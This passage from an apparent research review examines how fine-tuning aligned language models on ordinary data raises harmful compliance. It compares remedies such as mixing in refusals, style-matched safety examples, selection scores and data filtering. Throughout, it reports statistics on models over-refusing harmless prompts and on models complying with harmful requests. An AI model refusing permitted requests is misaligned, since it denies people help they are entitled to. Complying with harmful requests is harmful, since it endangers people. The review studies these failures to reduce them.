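Results without safety data conflict on whether mathematics training needs refusals at all. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.0% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K alone, whereas Cao and colleagues found 0.3% for Llama-3.1-8B at the same learning rate. The difference has several possible causes, since Zhang and colleagues adapted more of the network's matrices and used different test sets and a different judge. Until someone resolves the conflict, developers shouldn't assume that a dataset is safe because its answers can be checked.

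Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data added to GSM8K and measured over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest. Lower harmful compliance generally came with more over-refusal. Adding more safety data didn't always improve safety. A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced harmful compliance, but larger amounts sometimes raised it again, and adding more BeaverTails data also raised it.

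### A mixture in numbers of examples

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested a small mixture of ordinary and safety data. The ordinary data consisted of 1,800 instruction examples, 600 each in English, Korean and Chinese. The safety data consisted of 47 refusals that the original model had written in reply to harmful requests (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese).

Adding each refusal once gives 1,847 examples, of which 2.5% are refusals. Three passes in batches of 32 take 174 steps, compared with 171 for the ordinary data alone, and the model trains on a refusal 141 times. The average batch contains 0.8 refusals, and more than 40% of batches contain none. Adding five copies of each refusal gives 2,035 examples, of which 11.5% are refusals. Three passes then take 192 steps, and the model trains on a refusal 705 times, an average of 3.7 per batch.

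The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which a classifier flagged the model's answer, and the percentage of 250 harmless but alarming prompts that the model refused. The ranges cover two training runs.

| Measure | Original model | No refusals added | 47 refusals, once | 47 refusals, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, Korean | 5.2 | 15.5–18.9 | 8.2–8.6 | 6.2 |
| Flagged, English | 6.9 | 7.6–8.9 | 3.4 | 2.7–3.4 |
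| Over-refusal, Korean | 7.6 | 5.6 | 9.2–9.6 | 10.0–11.2 |
| Over-refusal, English | 9.6 | 6.0 | 14.4–15.2 | 14.8–15.2 |

Adding one copy of a set of 47 refusals removed about three-quarters of the rise in Korean, but in English it raised over-refusal from 24 of the 250 harmless prompts to 36 or 38. The first copy produced most of the benefit and most of the added over-refusal. Refusal in English had hardly needed protecting, so the mixture made the model more cautious in English than the original, about both harmful and harmless requests.

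The results in the column without added refusals give the instruction-following view some support it had lacked. Ordinary training on its own lowered over-refusal in every language tested and in every run, as that view predicts. The view also predicts a matching rise in harmful answers in English, but Nikkumbh and colleagues detected none.

The refusals came from the same public collection as the test requests, though from different items, so the result may overstate the benefit of mixing. On a second set of harmful requests, the model trained on the five-copy mixture still had a Korean rate 8.5 points below that of the model trained without refusals. No person has read the mixed models' answers. The classifier overstated the original rise, and it may also respond to the explicit refusal phrases that mixing teaches.

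The same 47 refusals caused less over-refusal when Nikkumbh and colleagues applied them through SafeGrad, a method that keeps them out of the dataset and instead adjusts each training update to reduce its conflict with them. With SafeGrad, the Korean rate was 8.2% to 9.6%, about the same as with one copy, while over-refusal in English was only 8.8% to 10.8%. This advantage did not hold for Granite 4.1, where SafeGrad raised over-refusal in English from 9.6% to between 21.6% and 25.2%.

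### How much ordinary data the refusals need

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, started with a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters that refused almost nothing, and wanted to teach it to refuse without making it refuse everything. Their six training mixtures all contained the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests. General data made up the rest, from 10% of the mixture (about 200 examples) to 60% (about 2,700).

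With 10% general data, the model refused all 16 harmful test requests but also 11 of 34 harmless ones. It refused 15 harmful and 3 harmless requests with 40%, 14 and 2 with 50%, and 15 and 4 with 60%. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%, but acknowledge that tests this small cannot separate it from neighboring values, since one answer changes the safety score by 6 points. The drop in refusals of harmless requests between 10% and 50% is large enough to take seriously, but the slight rise at 60% could easily be chance.

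In a more thorough test, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Its training mixture included 1,700 general examples, or 48% of the total. An earlier version with the same 1,539 refusals but only 200 general examples had refused half of the harmless requests in the small test. Raising the general data to 1,700 examples reduced that to 23.5%. Increasing the helpful answers from 145 to 280, with extra weight on requests about people in crisis, reduced it to 11.8%. Such requests sound alarming but deserve an answer, so they lie near the boundary, where a training example has the most effect according to the simple model.

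Refusals made up 44% of the final mixture. That share suits a model that has yet to learn refusal but is far too high for a company adapting an aligned model. The helpful examples would probably reduce over-refusal in both cases, since training on careful answers to harmless requests that sound alarming also reduced it in the *FalseReject* experiments.

### Which harmful requests to include

The selection method in *DataRx* rests on the idea that training on a refusal changes a model little if it would have refused anyway. Zhang and colleagues first tested this by dividing harmful requests from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They gave every request the same one-sentence refusal as its target, so only the requests differed. Training on the requests the model had answered led to lower harmful compliance in all three models.

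The full method replaces this division with a continuous score. From 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, it computes an average representation of each kind at every layer. The refusal score $\rho$ of a request with its reply is the reply's cosine similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful answer, averaged over the layers. A candidate for the mixture then scores

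$$s(x)=\rho(x,\,y_{\text{refusal}})-\rho(x,\,y_{\text{own}})$$

where $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's present answer. The highest-scoring examples are those in which the target refuses and the model currently complies. Leaving out the second term made the results worse in all six combinations of model and safety collection. For Llama and Aegis, average harmful compliance was 3.4% without it and 0.7% with it.

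The simple model predicts this result, since training on a refusal pushes $C$ down in proportion to the probability that the language model would have answered. It also explains why the refusals in the Korean experiment worked, even though the language model had written them itself and needed no correction at the start. Their effect is small at first and grows if ordinary training makes the language model more likely to answer those requests. Such refusals limit the shift toward answering, while refusals of requests that the language model already answers also teach it to refuse those requests.

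Zhang and colleagues state that the mixtures generally changed task accuracy by no more than about 2 points. For both Llama and Qwen, however, six of the seven accuracies reported for their selection method are identical to two decimal places whether the examples came from Aegis or BeaverTails. This looks like a copying error, so the figures for that method need checking.

Choosing the longest safety examples worked badly. In the same study, using the longest answers in Aegis left Llama at 53.7%, compared with 7.5% for random ones. Eiras and colleagues had already found that adding the 100 longest answers from a safety dataset when training Llama 3 8B on PIQA raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the refusal is mostly in the first few tokens, so a longer answer adds text without adding much refusal.

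### Matching the form of the ordinary data

If training on requests for poems makes a model readier to answer any request for a poem, training on refusals of harmful requests for poems should counteract this most directly. Xiao and colleagues based SafeStyle on this idea. They added 50 safety examples to 10,000 ordinary ones and gave the harmful requests the same style phrase as the ordinary requests. For comparison, they tested 50 safety examples with their original, varied wording, and the method of Eiras and colleagues, in which another language model rewrites the safety examples to imitate samples of the user's data. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests in the style of the training data.

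| Training style | No safety data | Original wording | Rewritten to imitate | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| News | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −8.2 |
| Legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespeare | +13.2 | −6.9 | −4.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −8.4 |

Fifty safety examples in their original wording removed more than half of the rise in harmful compliance for every style. Matching their style to the training data removed the rest, and made the most difference for poems, news stories and legal documents. In Qwen2.5-3B, legal-style training raised harmful compliance by 70.5 points with no safety data and by 44.5 with unmatched examples, but lowered it by 6.4 with matched ones. Rewriting the examples to imitate the user's data did no better overall than keeping the original wording, so a general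 resemblance may not be enough when one phrase defines the style.

Matching the style of the safety examples to the training data added little when that data was ordinary instruction data. Training Llama on Dolly raised its harmful compliance by 41.6 points without safety data, but lowered it by 3.7 points with 50 unmatched safety examples and by 4.5 points with 50 matched ones. Dolly's requests already vary in form, so varied safety data match them fairly well. This fits the style view, under which matching should matter most when the ordinary data are narrow.

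SafeStyle often left models complying with fewer harmful requests than before fine-tuning, which raises the question of over-refusal. The main comparison measures usefulness by the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and all the methods scored about the same. A model could do well on that measure and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, especially those written in the same style as the added refusal examples.

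Dolly has about 15,000 examples, so 50 refusals make up 0.3% of it. The *DataRx* mixtures contained about 70 to 100 safety examples each, and the Korean experiment used 47 different refusals. For aligned models, a few dozen to a hundred suitable examples have made a large difference in datasets of very different sizes. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 for their base models. Aligned models may need fewer because they still recognize harmful requests and only have to keep acting on that recognition. This would also explain why a few safety examples can repair models after training.

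For task-style data, the evidence for matching safety examples to the task is mixed. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three such datasets in their usual formats. Without safety data, the models complied with 14% to 18% of a set of harmful questions. When safety data made up half of the mixture, they complied with 0% to 3% if the safety examples were in a basic chat format, but 9% to 19% if the examples were rewritten to match the task. The large benefits of rewriting came on data deliberately altered to weaken safety. On PIQA, the rewritten examples also tended to cause more refusals of harmless prompts than the basic-format examples did, though fewer than the original model's 78%.

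The evidence for rewriting is somewhat stronger in the *DataRx* experiments. With Aegis, rewriting lowered average harmful compliance from 7.5% to 6.1% in Llama, 13.8% to 9.6% in Qwen and 37.8% to 30.1% in Mistral. It did not help where mixing had failed. After training on programming data, Mistral's rate was 83.3% with rewritten examples and 80.7% with the originals. With BeaverTails, the rate fell much further, from 59.2% to 20.5% in Llama, but there the rewriting model may also have replaced poor answers with safer ones.

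An easier kind of matching is to cover the grammatical forms users are likely to choose. In experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, refusals of harmful questions carried over only partly to harmful instructions, but a safety set of half questions and half instructions protected about as well as one of only instructions.

### Similarity to the original safety data

The advice to make mixed-in safety data resemble the ordinary data seems to contradict the finding that refusal lasts longer when a model's original safety data differ from its later training data. Hsiung and colleagues took their Llama 2 models, which had learned refusal from different selections of safety data, and fine-tuned each on Alpaca with and without safety examples added by Bianchi and colleagues' method. The table shows the percentage of answers to HEx-PHI requests that a classifier labeled harmful.

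| Original safety data | Alpaca alone | Alpaca with added safety data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.33 | 31.67 |
| 5,000 similar to Alpaca | 44.67 | 27.67 |
| 5,000 random | 41.33 | 23.00 |
| 5,000 dissimilar | 39.67 | 17.33 |
| all 7,774 | 32.33 | 21.67 |

Mixing helped every model, and it widened the gap between similar and dissimilar original data from 5 points to 10. With mixing, the 5,000 dissimilar examples did better than the full set of 7,774. The wider gap is about 31 answers if the test had 300 requests, so it is less likely than the 5-point gap to be due to chance. With only 1,000 original safety examples, the advantage of dissimilar data shrank to less than 4 points, and after mixing, the models trained on all three selections scored about the same as the model with no original safety data.

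The two pieces of advice concern different stages of training. Examples with similar inputs affect each other more strongly in training, whether they support or oppose each other. The model no longer trains on the original safety examples when it learns from Alpaca, so if their inputs resemble Alpaca's, the new updates strongly affect the weights behind the old refusals, and no example corrects the result. The model does train on added safety examples alongside the ordinary data, so if their inputs resemble that data, their updates act strongly on the weights it is changing and push them back toward refusal.

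A model's developer would therefore want the original safety data to differ from customers' data, but can arrange this only if they know what customers will train on. A customer would want the added refusals to resemble their own data. Hsiung and colleagues did not vary the style of the added data, so their experiment doesn't show how well the two measures work together.

### What a refusal should contain

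Many safety datasets use answers that begin with a stock refusal statement and then give a rationale explaining the danger. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts to see which one causes over-refusal. They trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied whether the target answers contained the refusal statement, the rationale or both. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models complied with. Lower is better for the two harmful sets and higher for the two harmless ones.

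| Model | Target answers | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| | rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | statement and rationale | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |
| | statement only | 5 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
| | rationale only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |

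When trained without the stock sentence, Llama answered 71% of the harmless XSTest prompts instead of 39%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at most 6 points. On four harder sets of harmful requests, models trained only on the rationale were about as safe as those trained on both the rationale and the stock sentence. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning to the end of the answer also raised Llama's compliance on the harmless XSTest prompts, from 39% to 60%.

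Kim and Kim argue that a stock opening leads the model to rely on surface cues. The same words follow every harmful request in training, so the model can learn to produce them whenever it sees a word like "shoot" or "kill", even in a question about taking photographs. A rationale, by contrast, has to fit the request. Consistent with this, rationales that named the requested action led to less over-refusal than general ones about "this kind of behavior". Llama complied with 80% of the XSTest prompts after training on the specific rationales and 66% after the general ones.

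Training on answers that begin with an explanation gives developers a way to reduce over-refusal without using fewer safety examples. But Kim and Kim used base models and a safety share of 20%, much higher than an aligned model seems to need. Aligned models also tend to open their refusals with a stock phrase, and this training could disturb that opening, as training on other ordinary answers does. The method therefore needs testing on aligned models before anyone relies on it.

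### Filtering the ordinary data

Filtering follows most directly from the similarity view, and it avoids teaching extra refusals. Before training, a developer using *DataShield* scores each ordinary example by how strongly it teaches compliance, then drops the highest-scoring ones.

Halving harmful compliance after training on Alpaca in this way meant removing 2,000 of the 10,000 examples, and the rate was still well above its original level. Xiao and colleagues kept Llama's rate below its starting level after training on Dolly by adding 50 examples and removing none. The two studies used different data and tests, but the difference between removing 2,000 examples and adding 50 is large. Reddy and colleagues also left out a fifth of the larger Tulu 3 collection, which amounted to almost 188,000 examples.

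Filtering out high-scoring examples also removed a disproportionate share of open-ended questions with long answers, which a developer building a general assistant may particularly want. A company whose whole dataset consists of requests for legal documents may have no safer subset to keep. Developers also have to repeat the scoring for every model, because examples that were relatively safe for one copy of Llama-3.1-8B were not safe for another.

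Rewriting answers in the model's own wording keeps the requests and most of the content, and in earlier experiments it removed much of the safety damage from training on Alpaca and Dolly. It also removes the new style of answering, which is sometimes the reason for fine-tuning. The fragility view supports starting training gradually, which requires no change to the data, so a developer can combine it with adding a few dozen refusals.
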